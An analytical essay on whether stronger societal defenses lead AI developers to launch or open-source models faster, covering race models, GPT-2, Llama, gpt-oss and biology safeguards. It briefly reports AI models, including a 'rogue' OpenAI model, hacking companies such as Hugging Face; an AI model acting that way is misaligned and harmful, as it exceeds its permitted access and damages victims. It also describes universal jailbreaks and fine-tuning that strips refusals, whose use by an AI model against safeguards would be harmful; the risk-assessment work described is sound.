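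A spokesperson said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. But in April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that the company was giving staff and outside groups days for tests that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. Eight people familiar with the process told Criddle that the tests had become less thorough, and people familiar with the matter blamed "competitive pressures". *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces her article.

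Less testing time doesn't necessarily mean worse tests. OpenAI said that automating part of the work let it finish sooner, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. The best reason to doubt this is the account of a GPT-4 tester, who said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automation can run a known test faster, but it may not shorten the time people need to discover what to test for.

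OpenAI had also committed to retraining versions of its models on specialist material, such as virology data, to see how dangerous a determined user could make them. Criddle reported that it had done this only to a limited extent, on an older and weaker model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports, as an example, that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI responded that there was no agreed way to run such tests and that it described its methods openly.

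If OpenAI's explanation is right, the shorter schedule is a mild form of risk compensation. Automated tests made checking a model faster, and the company used at least part of the time saved to launch earlier, when it could have kept the old schedule and tested more. This shows that a developer under pressure from rivals can use time saved on safety work to launch sooner, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would respond the same way to other people's defenses, because the improvement came from inside the company.

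### Customers, investors and computing power

The pressure on OpenAI in late 2025 came partly from competition for customers. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, but its website visits fell in November for the second time that year. Google said its Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. Among businesses, the investment firm Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's market share at 27 percent, behind Anthropic at 40 percent and ahead of Google at 21 percent. OpenAI disputed those figures and pointed out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Kahn and colleagues quote Altman as saying that "you just don't let any competitor get oxygen".

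Anthropic leads that market but faces the same pressure, because business customers who have switched once can switch again. Still, an OpenAI employee told Fortune that staff weren't worried about developers suddenly leaving en masse for Google. A short delay might have hurt the company less than the term "code red" implies.

OpenAI's finances made it harder for the company to be patient. Investors valued it at $500 billion, and Goldman reported that it was counting on raising another $100 billion while it spent more than it earned. OpenAI predicted nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025 and aimed to break even by 2030, but it had signed deals worth $1.4 trillion. According to Keegan, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman feared the company might be unable to pay for them if ChatGPT lost popularity.

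Large commitments to buy computing power make it more expensive to delay a launch. A company that rents a little capacity each month can hold back a model and cut its spending, but one that has promised to pay for years of capacity owes the money whether or not it launches anything. The more a developer has committed, the less its safety concerns can slow it down. On that reasoning, the deals would weaken OpenAI's restraint even if everyone at the company cared about safety as much as before.

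They would also eventually remove another limit on OpenAI's pace, its shortage of computing power. OpenAI has often lacked enough to do everything it wanted. In late 2024 it complained of struggling to find enough to meet demand for ChatGPT. A year later it had to take capacity and staff from advertising, shopping and agents to put more into ChatGPT. Better patches or vaccines wouldn't have sped up those projects, because they lacked engineers and chips.

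Know-how can also be the bottleneck. Kahn and colleagues mention rumors that several of OpenAI's large runs of pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of building a model, had failed in 2025 to produce a model better than earlier ones. If the rumors are true, the company's willingness to take risks didn't decide when its next big model arrived.

Neither shortage explains a company's decisions in the final weeks before a launch, when it already has a model. It still needs chips to run the model for customers, but it can choose to test for longer, start with fewer users or wait. The GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 disputes are both about those weeks. If better defenses make developers bolder, the change will probably come first in those weeks.

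### Evidence of restraint under competition

Companies do sometimes hold models back while rivals are launching theirs. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that Google would probably have released its own chatbot "maybe a few months" later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT first, in November 2022. The product still had many problems, and he didn't think people would have been comfortable with Google releasing it. His explanation is partly about what the public would accept from a company of Google's standing. OpenAI's launch changed that calculation, and Google declared a code red of its own. The public mocked its first Gemini models for producing historically absurd images. By Gemini 3, Google was confident enough to launch the model across its products on the first day.

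More recently, in September 2026, Meta said it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Competition was intense that month, and several developers had just released new models. If Meta's account is accurate, competition had not removed all of Meta's restraint.

When Meta made the statement, AI companies were under heavy pressure to show that they took safety seriously, so it had a reason to attribute any delay to safety. More important, "safety and security" could refer to flaws in the model that Meta could fix itself or to harm that it expected others to do with the model. Stronger outside defenses could have shortened the delay only in the second case. The delay is evidence that race pressure does not always determine when a company launches, but it does not show what Meta was waiting for.

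### Models of several developers

Trammell's model has only one developer. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Allan Dafoe and colleagues have modeled several developers competing to build a risky technology. Each one divides its effort between safety and performance. Higher performance improves its chance of winning but makes its system harder to keep safe, and a disaster caused by any one of them harms them all. When safety becomes easier to achieve, a developer can use some of the gain to improve performance.

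A very simple race built on similar assumptions makes the choice concrete. Two equal developers choose how far to go, *C*₁ and *C*₂. Each one's chance of winning is its share of the total, so the first wins with probability *C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂). With *S* again standing for other people's safety work, the chance that there is no catastrophe is e^(−(*C*₁ + *C*₂)/*S*). The winner gets 1, the loser gets *L*, which lies between 0 and 1, and in a catastrophe both get 0. The first developer maximizes

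expected utility = e^(−(*C*₁ + *C*₂)/*S*) × [*L* + (1 − *L*) × *C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂)].

Going further increases its chance of winning but reduces the chance that there will be anything to win. If neither developer can do better by changing course on its own, each chooses

*C* = *S* × (1 − *L*) / (2 × (1 + *L*)).

Both developers therefore speed up in exact proportion to outsiders' safety work, so the chance of survival never changes. It stays at 0.37 when the loser gets nothing and at 0.72 when the loser gets half as much as the winner.

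Rivalry causes all of this. With a fixed prize and no competitor, a developer could go as slowly as it liked and still win, so safety work would give it no reason to hurry. Each developer's response also strengthens the other's. Suppose the loser gets nothing and *S* rises from 2 to 4. If the rival stayed at *C* = 1, the first developer would speed up to *C* = 1.56. But the danger falls for the rival too, so it also speeds up, and both end up at *C* = 2.

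So far nothing but fear of catastrophe limits the developers. The table adds a ceiling of *C* = 1, as in the one-developer case.

| Safety work by others (*S*) | Loser gets half: each *C* | Loser gets half: survival | Loser gets nothing: each *C* | Loser gets nothing: survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 |

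Increasing safety work from *S* = 2 to *S* = 4 does not change the chance of survival in the milder race, because both developers still have room to speed up and do so. In the race where the loser gets nothing, the developers are already going as far as they can, so the same increase raises the chance of survival from 0.37 to 0.61. The harsher race is still the more dangerous of the two at every level of safety work until both reach the ceiling.

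The outcome therefore depends on whether the developers still have room to go faster. They have less room when the ceiling is lower. A bigger gap between winning and losing also leaves them less room, because it pushes them toward the ceiling. Indifference to other people's losses has the same effect, as it does for a lone developer.

The ceiling can also rise. If both developers obtain enough chips to reach *C* = 2, they will both do so in the harsher race at *S* = 4, and the chance of survival will drop back from 0.61 to 0.37. A shortage of computing power may be hiding compensation that would appear once the shortage ended. OpenAI has made $1.4 trillion of deals in the expectation that it will end.

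The model simplifies by assuming that developers are equally capable, anticipate each other's choices and know exactly how much safety work others have done. It also assumes that they race only once, while real companies launch several times a year and can see what happened last time. Like Trammell's model, it fits ordinary harms badly. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, plaintiffs sued OpenAI over a murder-suicide in Connecticut that they blamed partly on ChatGPT. A case like that can cost a company money and damage its reputation while its competitors carry on as before, so a developer might reasonably fear the lawsuit much more than its rival does and slow down alone.

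A real developer's row in the table depends on the decision it faces. When OpenAI moved engineers and computing power to ChatGPT, it was already building models nearly as fast as it could, so outside defenses could hardly have sped it up. When it chose a launch date for a finished model, it had weeks of leeway. A developer with a very dangerous finished model might have months, and then the state of society's defenses could matter much more.

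## Open-weight releases, from GPT-2 to today

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and modify. A company that runs its own chatbot can block a user, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things, and others can train out the protections it trained into the model. Protecting potential victims then depends mostly on defenses that other people control. For this reason, developers since 2019 have argued about society's defenses more openly when they publish weights than when they launch a chatbot.

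### GPT-2's nine months

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs by predicting one word after another. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only a version with 124 million. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the larger model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It knew other researchers could build the same model, but thought the delay would give the AI community time to discuss what to do.

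OpenAI then released the model in stages. A version with 355 million parameters came out in May and one with 774 million in August. Synced (2019) dates the full release to November 5. Between stages, partners studied the larger versions under a legal agreement. In May OpenAI described these partners as working "to improve societal preparedness", and hoped research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to publish more. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

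In November, OpenAI said it was "more inclined" to publish the full GPT-2 model because Cornell researchers had found its text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. People rated the two 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People on the forums it monitored had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it found nobody writing the code. This evidence covered amateurs better than professionals, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

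Detection results were less encouraging. OpenAI's best detector identified the full model's text about 95 percent of the time in tests where people had written half the samples. OpenAI judged this too low for the detector to be used alone. In August, it had estimated that a deployed system would probably need to reach 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

An example shows why the gap between 95 and 99.9 percent accuracy matters. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1 percent of them machine-written, and the detector is equally accurate on human and machine text. At 95 percent accuracy, it catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human-written ones, so only 16 percent of the posts it flags are machine-written. At 99.9 percent accuracy, 91 percent are.

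Detection also became harder as the model grew. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the episode, describes a simple detector that was 88 percent accurate on text from the smallest model and 74 percent on text from the largest, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

OpenAI therefore published the model although, by its own account, the defense it had studied most closely was inadequate. It took some comfort from a different defense. Social media companies catch fake accounts mainly by using information other than the text, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the importance of these methods "gives us some reassurance" that better fake text would not be enough to enable major misuse.

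OpenAI did cite protections that others had built when it explained why it was willing to publish GPT-2. But the remark is in a footnote, and the platforms were already using these methods before GPT-2 existed. No improvement in the methods between February and November explains why OpenAI published then.

Two other considerations carried more weight: more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and larger language models had already come out. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could reproduce the results anyway. OpenAI did hold the model back, but doing so gave less protection each month. Waiting also lost OpenAI no sales, because it had no product built on GPT-2.

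### Releasing first so that society adapts

Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the staged release had given others "time to adapt and react". Researchers could look for ways to limit misuse, and the public could become a little more skeptical of what it read. Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) likewise describes the small first release as an attempt to gain time, including time for society to adjust. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman made this a general principle for OpenAI, arguing that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI and to put regulation in place, and allows for "society and AI to co-evolve".

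This principle reverses the order of risk compensation, since the developer releases something first and others build defenses in response. If that is how people behave, a developer that waits for society to be ready may wait forever and would do better to release early and in small steps.

GPT-2 offers some support for this. Within months, researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Facebook were working on detectors. Another group built a tool that highlights unusually predictable words, which raised untrained readers' accuracy at spotting machine-generated text from 54 to 72 percent.

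There is less sign that the public adapted. Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that readers who noticed errors in GPT-2's news stories often explained the errors away and rated the stories credible because they sounded plausible.

Much of the defensive work also didn't require public weights. In May, OpenAI released about 250,000 samples of text for each model and setting, including from the two versions it was still withholding. Anyone could train a detector on the full model's writing six months before the public could run the model. But an attacker can retrain a model to write differently, which the samples don't capture. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, detection accuracy fell to 76 percent. Testing detectors against retrained models requires the weights, but OpenAI's partners had them under contract. The episode is good evidence that people prepare for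 models they can examine, but weaker evidence that the weights must be public first.

A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022, Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion through a website before it published the weights. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Releasing a model so that society adapts can turn into risk compensation if the developer then treats that adaptation as grounds for a bigger release. In Trammell's formula, with *k* at 1 and other people's safety work *S* at 2, the developer releases *C* = 1 and the chance of survival is 0.61. If the release alarms people into raising *S* to 3, survival would rise to 0.72 if the developer stayed at *C* = 1, but it moves to *C* = 2 and survival falls to 0.51. The example applies to a developer that uses the same reasoning about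 much more dangerous systems. It is not a criticism of what OpenAI did in 2019, because fake product reviews are far less serious than the catastrophe in Trammell's model.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Meta became the best-known American publisher of open-weight models after it released the first LLaMA model in February 2023. Its reasons at the time seem to have been competitive. According to GZERO Media, the company reportedly felt left behind by ChatGPT, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, proposed opening the model. The legal team warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might exploit it and that regulators would be concerned, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, sided with LeCun because he wanted to attract talent, hype and investors.

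Zuckerberg gave a fuller safety argument on July 23, 2024, in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models were safer against unintentional harm, where an AI system does damage nobody wanted, because more people could inspect them. For intentional harm, he said the deciding factor was the balance of power. If everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". As an example, he said the large AI systems on Meta's social networks catch the smaller ones that scammers use.

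Zuckerberg also proposed a test of marginal risk, which was whether a model helps an attacker more than information anyone can quickly find with a search engine.

His argument about computing power relies on society's defenses, but it does not require them to improve before Meta releases anything. The release itself is supposed to strengthen the defenders, who are supposed to win because they are larger and have more computing power. This depends mainly on three assumptions. Institutions have to use the model for defense, which a large technology company will do sooner than a rural hospital. More computing power has to provide more protection. And defense must not be so much harder than attack that the advantage in size disappears. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in a network, while its owner has to find and fix all the serious ones without interrupting service.

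Spam filtering meets all three conditions, which is probably why Zuckerberg chose it. Meta sees every message on its platforms, can block one in milliseconds and loses little if a few get through. He conceded that hostile states were a harder case, since they have plenty of computing power. But he argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal them, and would mostly deprive smaller companies and universities of access.

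Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to release a model openly if there were a significant change in what AI could do (Fortune, 2025). On July 30, 2025, he appeared to invoke that exception, writing that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". SiliconANGLE (2025) contrasted this with his letter from a year earlier.

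Meta then kept its next generation of large models closed. Zuckerberg attributed the caution to the models' growing capability. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, a news agency report in Business Standard, attributes the change to the poor reception of Llama 4, an open model from earlier in 2025. Both could have played a part.

Meta's next change helps to choose between these explanations. On August 10, 2026, it published the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model, in the coming weeks. AI had become far more capable in the intervening year, so if Meta had closed its models mainly because of their capabilities, it would probably have kept them closed. By then, though, Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek led in open-weight models, and Meta was struggling to keep up with OpenAI,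 Anthropic and Google.

Zuckerberg's own arguments were largely about rivals. He had set out the framework two weeks earlier in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, which Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarizes, and he developed it in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that any policy that delayed American models "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he worried more about centralization than about any of the specific risks others were discussing, and that the way to get checks and balances was to "put the technology in everybody's hands". Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* quotes him calling a balance of power that favors people "the foundation for addressing safety risks".

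In 2024, he argued that large institutions would keep small criminals in check. He later repeated that safety argument with a different emphasis, adding that individuals should also keep large institutions, including his competitors, in check. He did not point in either year to a defense that had recently become stronger.

Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that AI models had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and that one of the models was Meta's. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far more capable.

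Releasing Muse Glimmer is consistent with being careful about what to open. It has 30 billion parameters, runs on a laptop, and was made by distillation, which means Meta trained it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 itself is harder to reconcile with its caution in 2025. Meta also said that its independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. If those criteria consider how well defenders can cope, Meta's pace could come to depend on outside defenses. So far, its policy on open weights has followed its competitive position more closely than anything else.

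### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first large language model with published weights since GPT-2. Altman had said early that year, soon after DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In July he postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests, saying that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out.

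*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI assessed the danger of gpt-oss. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refused harmful requests. Those tests show little about what an attacker could do by retraining the model, so the researchers retrained gpt-oss themselves. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could improve gpt-oss but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

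They started by rewarding the larger of the two gpt-oss models for answering dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser, questions written by specialists, and lab protocols containing mistakes that another model had deliberately inserted. They also trained it in hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

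They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
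| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| Four biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0 percent without hints | Not compared |

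Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but would not substantially advance them. They write that these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

The gap between gpt-oss and the Chinese models was probably smaller than it looked, because the researchers did not retrain the Chinese models. But the data they used to retrain gpt-oss were limited and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, so a patient attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's original training data, with no substantial effect on its biology scores, which is discouraging for developers who hope to make open models safe before release.

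Two considerations supported the release: retrained gpt-oss remained below a capability threshold, and other developers had already published models nearly as good. Neither measures society's defenses. Gpt-oss would have scored the same even if DNA suppliers had started screening every order in July 2025. Its scores would also have been the same if DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had never published their models, but the release would then have added much more to what an attacker could download. Wallace and colleagues say they gave the comparison with other developers' models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because OpenAI can do so little after publishing weights.

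Small marginal risks can also add up to a large one. Suppose each new open model scores 4 points higher than the best one before it on some test of dangerous skill. Every developer can truthfully say it added only a little, but after ten releases the best open model is 40 points better. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk too, so that a series of small steps doesn't bring open models to the High or Critical level.

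Their absolute test stopped that process in principle, since a model that reached High would have failed it. But they expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that to keep releasing models safely, developers would probably need new technical methods and "broader investment into technologies that make society more resilient" to biological, cyber and other threats.

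This is as close as anyone at OpenAI came in that period to making future releases depend on outside defenses. The researchers did not say how resilient society would have to be, and they were not setting company policy. But if OpenAI adopted the idea, better biodefense would let it publish models it would otherwise keep closed.

### Resilience or restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case for relying on society's defenses in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation, and prefer resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm.

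They argue that nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. The replications of GPT-2 within six months are consistent with this. They also consider restriction brittle. If safety depends on a few companies restricting access to their models, a single theft or leak can undo it, and society will have had less reason and less opportunity to prepare.

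Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that the primary defenses against misuse have to be outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email often can't tell whether the request comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. The email provider can see that the same account sent the message to 50,000 strangers, and the browser can warn people who click on the link. They also think AI may help defenders on balance in software security, because companies can use it to find flaws in their products before shipping them.

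In 2026, a rogue OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because the leading closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to Business Standard. Those restrictions, designed to stop attackers, had hindered a victim. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open models was important for protecting things like voting and benefits systems, even though he distrusted Zuckerberg's motives.

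The best reply accepts that dangerous abilities will eventually spread but argues that delay is still valuable. Attackers can use published weights the same day, while defenders have to learn what has changed, find money and staff, and repair systems that they often cannot switch off. If a developer waits six months and defenders use the time, most of the harm may be prevented, even though the ability ends up just as widespread. A delay achieves little if nobody uses it, which is a reason to organize the defenders. A developer can also lift its restrictions for vetted defenders only, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. This partly answers the Hugging Face example, though a small company under attack may still not have been vetted.

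Narayanan and Kapoor could respond that a temporary delay is compatible with resilience, and to that extent the two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. They still disagree about how long developers can hold back a capability before somebody else publishes it, and how much defenders would do with the time. GPT-2 suggests that the delay can last months and that the results for defenders are mixed, since several new detectors appeared but the public still believed the fake news.

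Zuckerberg's argument about computing power also works better for some dangers than others. It works reasonably well for spam, because a platform can update its filter in hours. Software patches can take months to reach everyone who needs them. An outbreak is the hardest case, because defenders must make, test and distribute vaccines or drugs while the disease spreads, and having more chips than the attacker speeds up only part of that work.

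## Biology safeguards and outside biodefenses

Someone who gets past an AI model's safeguards and learns how to make a biological weapon still faces other obstacles. A DNA supplier may refuse the order, and the laboratory work may fail. If the weapon works, a health agency may spot the outbreak early, and vaccines and masks may limit it. In principle, a developer could consider these obstacles when deciding how strictly to guard its models.

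Between May 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI explained several decisions to tighten or loosen their biology safeguards. They mostly cited what their models could do and how well their own filters worked. When they discussed outside defenses, they usually called them weak or urged governments to build them.

### Precaution in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter protections than its earlier models had. These include classifiers that block a narrow range of answers about weapons, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's parameters. *Activating ASL3 protections* acknowledges that Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic's policy required the stricter level for any model that the company could not show was safely below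 the threshold for needing it.

One of Anthropic's tests shows why it was unsure. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times. But the Opus 4 score had a margin of plus or minus 13 points, so even if the internet group's score was exact, the true ratio could have been from 2 to 3. The group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and Anthropic kept that model at the lower level.

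Anthropic also wanted practice with the stricter protections. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but the company prepared them anyway because it expected a later model to need them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Because of this preparation, doubts about Opus 4 did not have to delay its launch.

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025), OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach its High threshold for biology. It did not think it acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It had already put early versions of the safeguards on models below the threshold, such as o3, and used the experience to improve them.

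An OpenAI executive said in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (Axios, 2025) that the safeguards needed "near perfection". People at the company would have to catch harmful uses that the automated filters missed and act before anyone was harmed. So OpenAI was planning to stop an attack itself, without relying on a DNA supplier or a health agency to stop it later.

On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in biology, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm and called the decision precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same reason for treating a version of the company's next flagship model as High. *Risky Business*, from the biosecurity organization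 NTI, praises this willingness to act without proof.

Both companies took a real precaution by accepting the burden of stricter safeguards before they had proof that they needed them. But they then released the models with those safeguards, and neither gave a change in outside defenses as a reason.

### Fable 5's broad filter

Anthropic faced a sharper trade-off in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the first model of its capability that the company had offered to the general public. Fable 5 came with classifiers that send most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

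Anthropic gave two reasons for going beyond its earlier, narrow filter. It was concerned that well-resourced malicious groups would try to use its models for very risky research, and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, which used unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of viruses that carry gene therapies into the body. Models of Fable 5's class, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, outperformed specialized protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

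In February, Anthropic had been reluctant to extend its filters to this kind of work. It wrote that blocking every use relevant to new weapons could seriously harm beneficial research, and that it was unclear whether any way of making the risk very low would justify the harm to society. By June it was willing to accept much of that harm, at least temporarily.

Anthropic accepted overly broad biology safeguards partly because, it said, its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The broad filter let programmers and office workers use the model right away, while biologists had to wait.

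On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the filter after rewriting the rules that define which requests are dangerous, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In the company's tests, Fable 5 sent a less capable model about 85 percent fewer biology requests than before. It could now answer most questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but it still sent requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules to the less capable model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

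Anthropic said it could narrow the filter because the new classifier was better at telling harmless questions from risky ones. It did not mention stronger DNA screening, better vaccines or any other defense outside the company. It did describe outside threats, citing an assessment by American intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs.

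The narrowing could be a mild form of risk compensation for a developer safeguard. As a safety margin, Anthropic's original filter also blocked requests that were very likely harmless. The new filter blocks fewer of them, so Anthropic used some of the classifier's added precision to give users more access. If the classifier is as precise as Anthropic believes, this adds little risk.

### What goes into the risk estimate

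Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is the company's most detailed account of how dangerous its models are in biology. It rated the risk that the models would contribute to a catastrophe with known biological or chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic expects that an attacker without expertise would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. The classifiers would block those answers, so the attacker would need a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any question in the field. The jailbreak would also have to leave the model's abilities mostly intact. Anthropic had expected such jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most 10 to 20% of days, but it had not learned of any public one since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025. It had found some privately, through outside testers and a program that pays up to $45,000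 for a new one, and fixing these had taken longer than it had hoped.

Anthropic also considered other ways an attacker could get dangerous answers from the model, such as buying a jailbreak on the black market, stealing the model's parameters or abusing a trusted user's account. The published argument does not rely on outside defenses, and it does not lower the estimate to account for the chance that a DNA supplier refuses an order or a vaccine arrives in time. Anthropic removed some passages for public safety, so it may have considered more than it published.

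Outside defenses matter more in how Anthropic decides which dangers to prioritize. It focuses on biological weapons partly because robust defenses against them are hard to build, unlike defenses against hacking, and because an attack might come without early warning. Anthropic found it hard to imagine AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing the AI-assisted danger from entirely new weapons. It ranks chemical weapons lower, partly because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give others a chance to notice.

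Anthropic has turned part of this reasoning into a general criterion that it should focus more on prevention when a threat is harder to detect early and respond to. This is the clearest sign in biology that a developer's caution depends on society's defenses. If health agencies could reliably detect a new pathogen within days, Anthropic would have less reason, by its own criterion, to focus on prevention. It has not said how good detection would have to be, or which safeguards it would then relax.

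OpenAI notes in its June 2025 post that attackers still need laboratories and sensitive materials, but adds that these barriers "are not absolute". It does not use them to justify weaker safeguards.

The table shows how the two companies treat the main outside defenses.

| Outside defense | In Anthropic's February 2026 risk estimate | In OpenAI's 2025 post and 2026 biodefense plan |
|---|---|---|
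| DNA-synthesis screening | No credit | Called for stronger screening in 2025 and briefly supported it again in 2026 |
| Disease surveillance | No credit. Lack of early warning is a reason to focus on prevention. | Called for better detection in 2025 and made early warning a main part of the 2026 plan |
| Vaccines and drugs | No credit. Robust defenses are hard to build. | Promised to help partners develop them |
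| Protective equipment and clean air | No credit | Included in the 2026 plan |

Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of getting past a developer's safeguards and then a 10 percent chance of turning the answers into a working weapon, for an overall chance of 1 in 1,000. If better DNA screening cuts the second figure to 5 percent, the overall chance falls to 1 in 2,000. A developer that was content with 1 in 1,000 could now let its safeguards fail 2 percent of the time, which would bring the overall chance back to 1 in 1,000. A developer that gives outside defenses no credit, and judges its safeguards only by how often they fail, would keep them at 1 percent, and the public would get the full benefit of the screening. Anthropic's published estimate is closer to the second approach.

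Its threshold tests have a similar effect. The Deloitte graders marked written plans, and nobody tried to buy DNA. Tighter screening by real suppliers would have changed the scores only if the marking scheme took it into account. However, Anthropic says it would reconsider its analysis if the route to a weapon became more or less complex, and universal DNA screening would make it more complex. Anthropic could therefore give credit for an outside defense later without changing its method.

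The February estimate did change later, but because of a failure inside the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its next risk report, in August, that its biology classifiers had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

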